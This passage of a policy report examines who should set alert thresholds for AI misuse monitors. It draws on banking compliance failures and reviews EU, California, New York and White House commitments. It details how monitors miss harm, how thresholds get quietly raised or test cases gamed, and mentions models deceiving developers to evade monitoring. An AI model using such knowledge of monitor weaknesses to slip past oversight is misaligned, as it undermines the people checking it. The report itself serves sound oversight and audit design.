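Critics of a lower standard can argue that $20,000 leaves out most of the harm. A user who fears the police may stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, and OpenAI loses its chance to direct that person to help. Other users lose some freedom to write privately about dark subjects. The police may also stop taking the reports seriously if nearly all of them are false alarms. If these harms raised *h* to $1 million per innocent person reported, the cut-off would rise to about 11%. A user whom several trained reviewers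 want to report probably exceeds the cut-off at $20,000 but quite possibly not the one at $1 million, so the argument over cases like this one depends largely on how much harm a mistaken report does.

A company can also face liability under privacy law for reporting too readily. Jung explains that under South Korean law, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators may have to show an urgent threat to life or safety. The company may face a claim for breach of privacy if it reports, or for negligence if it stays silent. Jung adds that a company that searches for dangerous users may bear more responsibility than one that never looked. In its case against Merrill Lynch, the SEC created a similar problem by using the firm's own samples as evidence.

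The courts may settle part of this. Victims and their families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026, and students and school staff filed 30 more in September. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. It wants compensation and a court order to improve how the company handles conversations about violence, so a judge could help set the standard. But the province's case depends on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

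### What laws and commitments require

Five sets of rules and promises are relevant to monitors at the largest developers, but none specifies an alert threshold or expressly requires a company to record one.

| | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | In force, with fines possible since August | Safeguards in general |
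| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | In use | Safeguards, their documentation and the resources behind them |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January | Whatever the developer puts in its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| White House Accord | No | First deadlines on December 31 | Whether monitoring works as intended |

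#### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary that the code requires.

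The code lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Developers that sign must describe their safeguards and their limits to the EU's AI Office. Their management must also ensure that the people responsible for these risks have suitable staff, money and computing. This requirement is the nearest equivalent in AI rules to the instruction that US banks should not set their alerts solely to match their staffing. A European official could plausibly use it to ask how many alerts a company raises and how many people read them. The official would have a harder time if the company had never checked a sample of cases below its threshold, because the code does not specifically call for that test.

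These duties cover only very large harms. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework clearly covers a monitor that detects requests for help with biological weapons, and it may cover one that detects agents escaping the company's control. The attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, so the framework does not cover the standard for telling the police about such a user. It also does not cover the threshold for a monitor that detects stalkers.

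#### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has a similar limit. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

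The developer decides how specific its framework is. If a company promised to keep its monitor's recall above 90%, the state could penalise it for letting recall fall to 60%, but a company that promises only to use "classifiers" can set them almost however it likes. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. The penalty is also too small to be much of a deterrent. In the earlier invented example, the less sensitive setting saved the company $45,150 a day on reviews, enough to cover a $1 million penalty in 23 days.

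New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which enforces Part 504, the rule on banks' monitoring. The department's staff therefore already know how to question an alert threshold. Whether they question AI developers' thresholds will depend on how the office interprets its job, since the act covers frameworks and incidents rather than thresholds.

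Congress could override both state laws. In March 2026, the White House (2026) proposed a national framework that would do so, but Congress had not enacted it. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

#### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it morally binding, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that resemble a bank's. The company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and an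 outside auditor assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from all three.

The internal team's task of checking that a monitor operates as intended comes closer to covering thresholds than anything in the statutes. The team has to know what the monitor is meant to do, which could lead the company to write down a target for recall or a reason for the threshold. But a monitor can operate as intended even when the intention is bad, as U.S. Bank's software did when it raised 500 alerts a month.

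In early December, the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

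The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor might help write the standards and then judge whether the company meets them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, and about evaluators who accept a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who can perform them, but the warning is sound. The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. The order against Bank of America, by contrast, gave the regulator a say over the consultants and the scope of their work.

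Whether an audit examines alert thresholds will depend on its scope. The companies agreed to controls that keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could approve these controls after confirming that a monitor exists and raises alerts on test cases, without checking what it misses at its current threshold or whether anyone has time to read the alerts.

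Microsoft, whose filters many businesses use, did not sign the accord and so isn't covered by it. These laws and promises also place no general duty on a customer who loosens a filter, although the EU has separate rules for deployers in high-risk areas such as hiring. A customer could turn off the only filter it controlled even if the model's developer had an audited monitor and a board committee to oversee that monitor.

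## Who should hold the decision: the options compared

The banking cases are reasonable evidence that whoever pays for reviews should not set an alert threshold alone. They are weaker evidence about who should set it, because AI monitors work under different conditions.

### What does not carry over from banking

US banks are legally required to report suspicious activity to a single agency, FinCEN. An official can compare one bank's filings with those of similar banks and ask why it files so few. AI developers report certain serious incidents to governments and a few users to the police, but no single office collects reports of the ordinary misuse their monitors find, so no public count would fall if a developer halved its alerts.

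Testing a rule once a year may be enough for banks, which can keep the same rule for years, but AI developers replace their models within months and have to rebuild or at least retest a probe for each new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. The hypothetical company that sampled 0.5% of its unflagged sessions needed ten months to estimate what its probes missed, and by then it would probably have been running a different model.

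The harms are also much rarer. The invented bank found 15 reportable events in 500 reviews below its threshold. The AI company's probes missed five harmful sessions a day among about 980,000 unflagged ones, so finding 15 at random would take about 2.9 million reviews. AI companies therefore have to plant simulated cases in their traffic, and whoever writes the simulations strongly influences which thresholds look acceptable.

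A threshold that is too low also harms people, because an AI monitor can block an innocent user immediately. Testing the threshold is more intrusive than at a bank, where investigators read payment records. An AI company's reviewers may read what someone told a chatbot about an illness or a marriage, even though nothing in the conversation was suspicious.

Finally, most of the reviewers at an AI company are models. U.S. Bank had to recruit investigators before it could read more alerts, while an AI company can read more within hours by giving its reviewing models more computing. But it could use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model, so computing limits review as staffing did at the bank. When an AI company says it lacks the capacity to review alerts, it often means that it would rather use the capacity for something else. According to Reuters articles collected in the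 Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was putting so much into virtual reality and AI around 2023 that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of its computers and merely "keep the lights on".

### Six possible decision-makers

Suppose the invented AI company with 10 million sessions a day wants to move from setting A, which catches 90% of harmful sessions, to setting B, which catches 60%. It would save about $45,000 a day on reviews but miss 30 more harmful sessions a day. Any one of six parties could make the final decision.

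| Who decides | What they can see | What they gain from a wrong setting | What might have happened at the banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Alerts, complaints and costs | Lower costs, fewer blocked customers | The same as under TD Bank's flat budget |
| Safety officer | Alerts, and tests of what the monitor misses | Less risk of blame, if the threshold is too low | An end to U.S. Bank's caps, if the officer had a veto |
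| Board | What executives tell it | Higher profits | More investigators at U.S. Bank, if the board knew |
| Customer | Its own users | Fewer complaints | Long delays, as when Merrill Lynch relied on its parent's system |
| Outside auditor | Several companies, briefly | Repeat business | A warning that ING never sampled, but perhaps no discovery at U.S. Bank |
| Regulator | Reports from the whole industry | Less blame or less lobbying, depending on the error | No cut from 1,500 alerts to 500 at U.S. Bank, but perhaps more frozen thresholds like Merrill's |

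The researchers cited below wrote about AI safety decisions in general. They did not apply their arguments to alert thresholds or to the bank cases, so those applications are this report's inferences.

### The product team

The people who run a monitor know it best. They notice false alarms quickly, hear from blocked users and can change a threshold the same afternoon if a new trick gets past the monitor. Anybody else would be slower and depend on them for the figures. But setting B would help the team meet its budget. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who evaluate a model are often the ones who developed it. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, consciously or not.

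Meta's internal documents show that a company can set a very high threshold when its revenue depends on it. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It let likely scammers below that level keep advertising but charged them higher prices. If the estimates were accurate, the earlier rule for freezing accounts implies that Meta was acting as if banning an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as banning a scammer prevented.

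Meta also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to avoid any action that could cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025. By Meta's own estimate, scams and banned goods brought in about 10% of its revenue, so the team could have removed only about 1.5% of that income. A Meta spokesman said the estimate was too inclusive and the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He may be right about the limit, because Meta also planned to cut that share of revenue from 10% to 7.3% by the end of the year. But according to the documents described in Fortune (2025), when enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta also wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

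The risk of losing customers may not be enough to make a product team protect people from harm. Meta's spokesman said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams, yet Meta's staff found in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of fraudulent messages. Those victims were Meta's own users and could at least complain. The woman whose address a stalker looks up with an AI agent may not be a customer at all, so the developer has even less to lose by failing her.

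### A safety officer outside the budget

Schuett notes that AI developers did not seem to have adopted the three lines of defence common in banks. A safety officer in the second line could refuse setting B without missing a savings target, and would understand the monitor well enough to judge the benefit of refusing.

An officer who understands the problem can still be ignored. Nobody at U.S. Bank answered when its anti-money-laundering officer asked for a meeting about staff. OpenAI may have had a similar problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. An officer therefore needs a veto over the threshold and a way to reach the board without going through the executive who controls the budget.

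With that much power, the officer might be too cautious. Suppose the company's monitor has a setting C, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Compared with setting A, it would catch five more harmful sessions a day and raise about 90,000 more alerts. At $5 a review, each extra catch would cost about $90,000, more than the $50,000 loss it would prevent. Setting C would also interrupt many more innocent users. An officer who fears blame for a missed attack and doesn't pay for reviews has a strong incentive to choose it anyway.

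The company could reduce this problem by having someone other than the officer decide how much harm the monitor may miss. The officer would then check whether a proposed threshold met that limit, and would have less room to err in either direction. The chief executive could still appoint a deferential officer, which is a good argument for having the board control the appointment.

### The board

Directors can provide more money and replace executives who refuse to spend it. They also have the authority, which no engineer has, to decide whether 40 missed sessions a day is acceptable.

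Outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and Schuett says executives may tell them what they want to hear. A U.S. Bank executive, for example, removed the alert caps from a presentation, so a board that relied on it would not have learned about them. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and tells it how far to trust management's figures. He accepts that such a team slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if its members can recognise a bad practice. Many developers would also have to create one. His earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), notes that medium-sized research labs usually had none.

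In the invented example, even a fully informed board would choose setting B if it considered only the company's finances. A committee that meets four times a year also cannot approve every threshold on every new model. The board is better placed to set limits and budgets than to choose the thresholds.

### The customer, and whether liability would help

A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows its own users. A tutoring service for children should probably have a lower threshold for sexual content than a publisher of crime novels, and the model's developer may not know which of them is sending a request. Banks divide their customers into segments for the same reason.

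The customer loses money when the filter blocks a paying user, but it may lose nothing when the filter misses a harm to somebody else. Liability could correct that. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer and Peukert, 2023) argues that liability should be the key regulatory mechanism, carefully allocated between developers and deployers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, also calls for "robust legal liability", along with regulation and an end to the race between developers. In the example, if whoever chose the threshold had to pay $50,000 for each missed session, setting A would be cheaper for them, so nobody would need to require it.

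Relying on liability to govern thresholds depends on victims being able to show who was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and several companies share responsibility. A victim would have to use the defendant's own records to prove that a monitor scored the session, that the score fell below the alert threshold and that a lower threshold would have prevented the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says liability has a vital role when people misuse products but is much weaker as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models.

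Insurers could add some pressure before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covered thousands of customers would see more incidents than any one of them, and could refuse to cover a company that turned its filter off. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurers' influence is limited to harms their customers are liable for. If a customer isn't liable for harm to a stalker's victim, its insurer has no reason to try to prevent that harm.

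Small customers also can't measure how many harmful sessions their filters miss. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a service with 1,000 sessions a day will have a harmful one about every 100 days. It could run for years without learning whether its filter catches 90% of them or 60%. A reasonable compromise is to let customers lower the threshold freely but raise it only within a range that the developer has tested.

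### An outside auditor

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors with access to confidential information, because companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. They say publishing more information would not solve the problem, since some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. The point about secrecy applies well to alert thresholds, because publishing a threshold helps people evade it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

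An auditor who set the threshold would later have to judge its own choice, the kind of conflict Desai warns about. It makes more sense for the auditor to design the test. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of confirming a company's.

Auditors have limits even as testers. The company usually pays them, which gives them a reason to be agreeable. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators in early 2026 rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, and they had a fraction of the developer's computing power. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. U.S. Bank gave its own regulator incomplete answers for years, so an auditor on a three-week visit might well have missed the caps.

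Some of these problems have partial solutions. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, reviews after every major release and automated checks in between. Desai describes a new scheme for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter. Companies' claims about their safeguards are also often too vague to verify. An auditor can't do much with a promise to use "automated detection", but could test a promise to catch 85% of a certain kind of request.

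### A regulator who fixes the number

A common rule would stop a careful company from losing business to a careless one. Regulators in other industries set numerical limits, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives some examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

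But these are limits on harm, and an alert threshold is a setting on a monitor. A rule that every monitor must raise an alert at 0.80 would achieve very little, because different monitors' scores aren't comparable. A company could also keep to the legal threshold but change the scores. If it squared them all, a session that used to score 0.85 would score 0.72 and raise no alert.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes three types of regulation. Prescriptive regulation dictates what a company must do, performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the company choose how to reach it, and management-based regulation requires the company to assess its risks and make its own plan. Most Western AI rules are management-based, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). *From Principles to Rules* (2024) classifies regulation by how specific its requirements are. For alert thresholds,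 requiring a threshold of 0.80 is too specific and requiring "adequate monitoring" is too vague. A maximum miss rate (100% minus recall) lies between them.

A regulator could still set the wrong miss rate. The public would blame it more readily for a disaster than for thousands of false alarms, which gives it a reason to be too strict, while developers would lobby for a looser limit. The regulator also knows less about the monitor than the developer does. Koessler and colleagues warn that numerical limits tempt companies to produce low estimates, so the regulator might have to check those estimates or make its own.

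### Dividing the decision

A seventh arrangement would give each party the part of the decision it is best placed to make. It doesn't come from any single published source, but it is a form of performance-based regulation and resembles the "regulatory markets" proposals, in which the government sets outcomes and licensed private regulators decide how to achieve them.

A regulator or a standards body would first set the highest tolerable miss rate for each kind of harm and the test for measuring it. The developer would propose an alert threshold and submit the test results, and its second line would approve or refuse the proposal. Nobody could raise the threshold for lack of staff or computing without recording how much more harm the company expected to miss and who had accepted that increase. Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar for risk limits, with a duty to notify the board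 or the regulator, who might have a veto.

If only harmful events that score below the threshold count as misses, a company can leave the threshold alone and cut coverage or let alerts pile up without recording more misses. So a miss should mean any harmful event that no reviewer examined in time to act, whatever the reason. Test cases would then have to pass through the whole system, including the review queue.

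Suppose the standard allows a miss rate of up to 15%, and the company must show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. An auditor plants 400 simulated cases in the traffic. At setting A the company misses 40, or 10%. The upper confidence limit is about 13%, so it passes. At setting B it misses about 160 and clearly fails. If the auditor had planted only 50 cases and the company had missed five, the rate would still be 10%, but the upper limit would be about 20% and the company would fail. The standard has to specify the size of the test, or companies and auditors will argue over what a pass means.

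The capacity rule is a weaker version of the ban that New York proposed for banks and then dropped. It allows a company to save money, and nobody has to guess at motives if the request for a change states its reason. A manager could still give a false reason, so the record should include an estimate of missed harm for every threshold increase, whatever the stated reason.

### A small deployer, a surge and a new model

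A start-up with four employees and 1,000 sessions a day has no second line and can't afford 400 simulated cases. Desai warns that expensive assessments would shut out smaller firms. The model's developer could run the test once for all its customers and offer a range of thresholds that passed. The start-up could choose any threshold in that range, but would need the developer's approval to go outside it. This is cheap, but the developer wants to keep its customers, so it might approve exceptions too readily. The arrangement also fails for a start-up that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because no developer supervises its monitor. It would have to buy a tested monitor or accept a simple default from the standards body.

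Suppose alerts at setting A jump overnight from about 10,000 to 40,000, and the company can read only 12,000 a day. A software fault may be producing false alarms, or a new way of misusing the model may be spreading. If harm hasn't increased, about 0.2% of the alerts come from harmful sessions. If harm has increased in proportion to the alerts, about 0.9% do. A random sample of 2,000 alerts would contain four or five harmful sessions in the first case and about 18 in the second. Reviewing the sample would cost $10,000 and could be finished in a day.

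If the cause is a fault, the manager on duty should be able to raise the threshold at once, then record the decision and get the second line's approval the next day. The higher threshold should expire automatically, because TD Bank's pause of a cash rule was supposed to be short but lasted at least a decade. The company should also keep the unread alerts, which ING did not do, so that reviewers can go back to them.

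If the harm is real, raising the threshold is the worst response. If the 28,000 alerts that the company can't read were like the others, they would include about 250 harmful sessions a day. At $50,000 each, society would lose roughly $12.5 million a day, while reviewing all 28,000 would cost $140,000. The company should move computing from other work to its reviewing models, and restrict the service if that isn't enough. It won't want to do either, but a named person would have to decide not to.

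When a new model is released, the old threshold should lapse that day, because nobody knows what miss rate it would produce on the new model. The tolerated miss rate stays the same. Before release, the company can test thresholds on simulated cases but has no real traffic to sample. A sensible default is to start with a lower threshold than the tests seem to require and let the developer raise it as evidence comes in. The second line will be under great pressure at this point. Schuett says that staff have strong incentives to find safety measures adequate when the alternative is a costly pause. An officer with a veto would find it hard to use if a test failed the night before a launch.

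### Objections to the divided arrangement

A developer could train its monitor on the test cases until the monitor caught nearly all of them but still missed real misuse. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of gaming in audits generally. The auditor can keep the cases secret and replace them often, but a monitor will always do somewhat better on simulations that resemble earlier ones. Real incidents discovered without the monitor, such as through a victim's complaint, are a valuable check because the company could not prepare for them.

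Companies might also treat the limit as a target. A company that catches 95% of harmful sessions could save money by dropping to 85% and still comply. British safety law, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, addresses this problem. Risk above a limit is unacceptable, and below that limit a company must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A company at setting B could hardly argue that spending $1,505 to avert a $50,000 loss is grossly disproportionate. A company at setting A would have a much better case against moving to C, which would cost $90,000 for each extra catch. Critics call this standard vague, and it would need examples, but it is less vague than a duty to have adequate safeguards.

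A standard that limited only the miss rate would let a company pass by flagging everything. The standard has to cover false alarms too, especially if alerts block users or lead to reports to the police. Otherwise it would recreate the problem in Takáts's model, where banks report every transaction and the reports become useless.

Some people will find any tolerated miss rate offensive, because it means an official has agreed to let some stalkers through. Koessler and colleagues answer the same complaint about risk limits by arguing that companies already make these decisions implicitly. A company that uses setting B has accepted 40 missed sessions a day, whether or not anyone has said so.

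The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows the right miss rates. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that numerical limits should inform decisions, not determine them. A miss rate on simulated cases is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, but choosing a limit still requires some idea of how much harm each miss does. A regulator could begin by requiring developers to run a common test and send it the results, without setting any limits for the first year. It could then set limits where the harm is well understood, such as images of child abuse, and leave the others until there is better evidence.

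This could start before any law requires it. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and nothing prevents them from including limits on miss rates. Limits that companies choose for themselves would probably be lenient, but even a lenient limit set in advance would constrain a company more during a budget cut than no limit.

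## What a threshold record and an inspection would contain

If different people propose, approve and audit a threshold, they all need the same facts. They could keep these in a threshold record, a short file that sets out the threshold, the reasons for it, the tests it was based on and every change to it. An inspector could then compare the record with what the monitor did.

### The record, field by field

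Suppose an AI company's monitor checks 10 million sessions a day for signs that a user is trying to stalk someone, and 100 of those sessions are harmful. The company runs it at setting A, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Its record on February 1 might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Use of an agent to locate or follow a private person | A harm that no monitor looks for |
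| Coverage | 10 million of 10.4 million sessions a day (96%), with overnight batch jobs left out | Unmonitored activity, as at TD Bank |
| Threshold | 0.80 on version 7 of the monitor | An old threshold on a monitor with new scores |
| Expected recall and false positives | Recall 90% (range 87% to 93%); false positive rate 0.1% (0.098% to 0.102%) | A threshold that nobody tested |
| Test data | 400 planted cases from an outside auditor, with the pass mark set in advance | A test against the monitor's own past alerts |
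| Review capacity | 12,000 alerts a day at $5 each; oldest unread alert six hours old | An alert cap, as at U.S. Bank and ING, or a backlog |
| Reasons | A lower threshold would cost $90,000 per extra catch; a higher one would save $1,505 per extra miss | A pretext |
| Dissent | One reviewer wants more test cases in languages other than English; answer due February 15 | A warning that nobody answered, as at U.S. Bank |
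| Approver | The risk officer, by name; the product manager proposed it | A manager who approves a saving in their own budget |
| Expiry date | May 1, or the next model release if sooner | A short pause that lasts a decade, as at TD Bank |
| Change log | January 12: raised from 0.78 to 0.80, with two more misses a day expected | Many small increases that add up |

Coverage and recall should appear together because the company catches only about 87% of stalking if it is as common in the batch jobs as elsewhere. The range for recall is wide because it is based on only 400 planted cases, 40 of which were missed. Reviewers read about 10,000 false alerts every day, so the range for false positives is narrow.

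The company should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, a company that intended to allow a miss rate of at most 10% could measure 18% and decide that 20% had been acceptable all along. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audits, borrowing the practice of pre-registration from the sciences. They also want an audit's findings to expire when conditions such as the model version or safety settings change. The threshold's expiry date applies the same idea.

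A large developer may have hundreds of thresholds, and nobody will maintain that many records by hand. Software can fill in most of the fields from logs, but people have to write the reasons, the objections and the approval. These fields are the most likely to become boilerplate, so the reasons should include at least one figure that could turn out to be wrong.

### When alerts double and the budget doesn't

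On March 1, the company releases a new model, and alerts rise from 10,090 a day to 20,180. There are still 100 harmful sessions a day, and the monitor catches 90 of them at a threshold of 0.80, but nobody at the company knows that yet. The reviewers can read 12,000 alerts a day, and the finance director won't pay for more.

An honest company would first find out where the new alerts come from. For three days, its reviewers read the 12,000 highest-scoring alerts and save the rest. A random sample of 500 alerts shows that more than a third come from delivery firms, whose agents look up home addresses all day. The company raises the threshold to 0.90 for delivery firms whose identity it has verified, which removes 7,000 alerts a day. It tests the change on 60 planted cases, disguised as delivery work, that the monitor caught at 0.80, and the monitor still catches all 60. With so few cases tested,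 the new threshold could still miss up to about 5% of such cases, so the company sets the change to expire after 30 days.

That leaves 13,180 alerts, or 1,180 more than the team can read. The manager asks for another $5,900 a day, and the finance director refuses. The risk officer then approves a threshold of 0.81 for all other users, also for 30 days. The monitor now misses four more of the 400 planted cases, so the manager records an expected increase of about one missed session a day, with a range from 0.3 to 2.5. The manager also records the refusal, with the finance director's name.

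A dishonest company would look for the score that leaves 12,000 alerts, find that it is 0.87, and raise the threshold to 0.87 for everybody. The manager would write "recalibrated for the new model" in the log and copy the recall figure from February.

| | Honest company | Dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts read per day | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Harmful sessions caught per day | 89 | 70 |
| Recall on record | 89%, from new tests | 90%, from February |
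| Reason on record | A refused request for $5,900 a day, and harmless alerts from delivery firms | "Recalibrated for the new model" |
| Expiry date | In 30 days | None |

An executive who looked only at alert counts, backlog and review costs would see no difference between the two companies. The dishonest company misses 19 more harmful sessions a day and saves only the cost of a short investigation.

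The honest company may still have made a poor decision, because the $5,900 would have bought about one catch a day and each miss costs society $50,000. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its use are good enough. The honest company would pass a compliance review of its threshold but might fail an adequacy review, though an inspector would at least know whom to ask about the decision.

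### Inspecting the dishonest company

An inspector first has to establish how many sessions there were, using a source that the monitoring team doesn't control. For customers' sessions, billing records are enough. The inspector picks March 9 after the fact, so that nobody could prepare for it, and counts 10.4 million customer sessions. Billing records miss the company's own use of the model, because a company doesn't bill itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all computing power to reveal undisclosed use, but they concede that this is technically hard and that less thorough audits will have to rely on what the company tells them.

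The inspector then compares the number of sessions in the billing records with the number in the monitor's log. The log has 10 million, which agrees with the recorded coverage. If it had 9 million, coverage would be about 87%, and the recall figure would overstate the monitor's performance even more. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman reported coverage gaps at OpenAI after it gave them deep access to its monitoring, including interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers.

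Next, the inspector applies both the old and the new threshold to the stored scores for March 9. The old threshold of 0.80 would have produced 20,180 alerts, while the new one of 0.87 produced 12,000, exactly as many as the team could read. U.S. Bank chose its score thresholds the same way in 2013, to reproduce its old limit. The inspector should also rerun the monitor on a few thousand stored sessions, in case the company has changed how it scores them.

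The match with capacity could be a coincidence, so the inspector compares the date of the change with the dates of budget decisions. The finance director froze the review budget on February 19, the new model came out on March 1, and the manager raised the threshold on March 4. These dates alone prove little, because budgets and models often change in the same quarter. The manager's message requesting the change would be better evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see decision logs, meeting notes and the allocation of computing power. For a monitor, auditors should also see the budget for reviewers.

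Reviewers may know things that were never written down. The inspector should interview each one without a manager present and ask how many alerts they handle, how long they have for each, and whether anyone has told them to close alerts faster. But many of the reviewers are models, and a model's account of its own work would be poor evidence. For those reviewers, the inspector should read every version of the instructions the company gave them and test each version on cases with known answers. Adding a line that tells the model to escalate only "clear" cases has much the same effect as raising the threshold, but it doesn't change the monitor's settings.

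The inspector also lists every test of the monitor, including abandoned ones, and looks for a decision after each bad result. On March 11, an engineer at the dishonest company tested the monitor on 100 planted cases, and it missed 31. Nobody lowered the threshold or wrote down why not. This is the most damaging finding so far, because it shows that the company knew the monitor was missing cases.

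### Looking for misses among ten million sessions

The inspector still needs an independent estimate of what the monitor misses, but would learn almost nothing from an unannounced random sample of unflagged sessions at this company, because only one session in 100,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews that find no harm, or $150,000 at $5 each. Even with the monitor switched off, 30,000 random sessions would contain no harmful ones about 74% of the time.

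Stratified sampling makes better use of the money. The inspector divides the unflagged sessions into bands by score and draws 2,000 from each over a week, for $30,000 in total.

| Score | Unflagged sessions per day | Harmful sessions among them | Expected finds in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.87 | 8,180 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200,000 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Below 0.50 | 9.78 million | 4 | 0.0008 |

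The inspector has a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful session in the top band. If *N* is the number of sessions in a band, *n* the number sampled and *x* the number of harmful ones found, then

estimated misses in the band = *Nx*/*n*,

and adding up the bands gives the total. Five finds in the top band would imply about 20 misses a day, with a range from about 7 to 48. That would be enough to challenge the threshold of 0.87.

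The method fails for scores below 0.50. The inspector will almost certainly find no misses there, and a single find would produce an estimate of nearly 4,900 misses a day, about 49 times the actual number of harmful sessions. Stratified sampling is therefore good at detecting misses caused by a manager raising the threshold, but bad at detecting a new kind of stalking that the monitor doesn't recognise.

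Planted test cases can cover the low scores, since the inspector knows how many there are and doesn't have to search for them. With 400 cases, the honest company would miss about 44 (11%) and the dishonest one about 120 (30%). The ranges around those rates, roughly 8% to 15% and 26% to 35%, don't overlap.

But planted cases test the monitor only on misuse that their author thought of. The author also has to invent a victim and put fake traces of her online, because the agent might otherwise find a real woman's address. If the traces look fake, the monitor may react to that rather than to the stalking. The company may also treat a tester differently from a customer. Brundage and colleagues warn that special treatment would undermine tests of how a company polices its platform, and they want legal protection for researchers who have to break the terms of use. An inspector with that protection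 could open and pay for ordinary accounts.

To stop companies from training their monitors on the test cases, Brundage and colleagues want them to promise not to view, keep or train on the cases without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding distinctive "canary" data to the tests, which makes it possible to detect later whether a model has trained on them.

### What to publish and what to keep back

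Besides its coverage and number of alerts, the company could safely publish the typical time to review an alert and its recall on planted cases. It could also publish how many times it raised a threshold in the past quarter and how many more misses it expected as a result. These last two figures would have distinguished the two companies in March if the dishonest one had reported them truthfully.

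It should keep the thresholds, the test cases and the rules for particular groups confidential. If the honest company announced its higher threshold for delivery firms, stalkers would try to pass as couriers. Detailed recall figures could be nearly as useful to them. A monitor that catches 93% of cases in English and 60% in Finnish needs fixing, but the public doesn't need to know about the weakness in Finnish until someone has fixed it.

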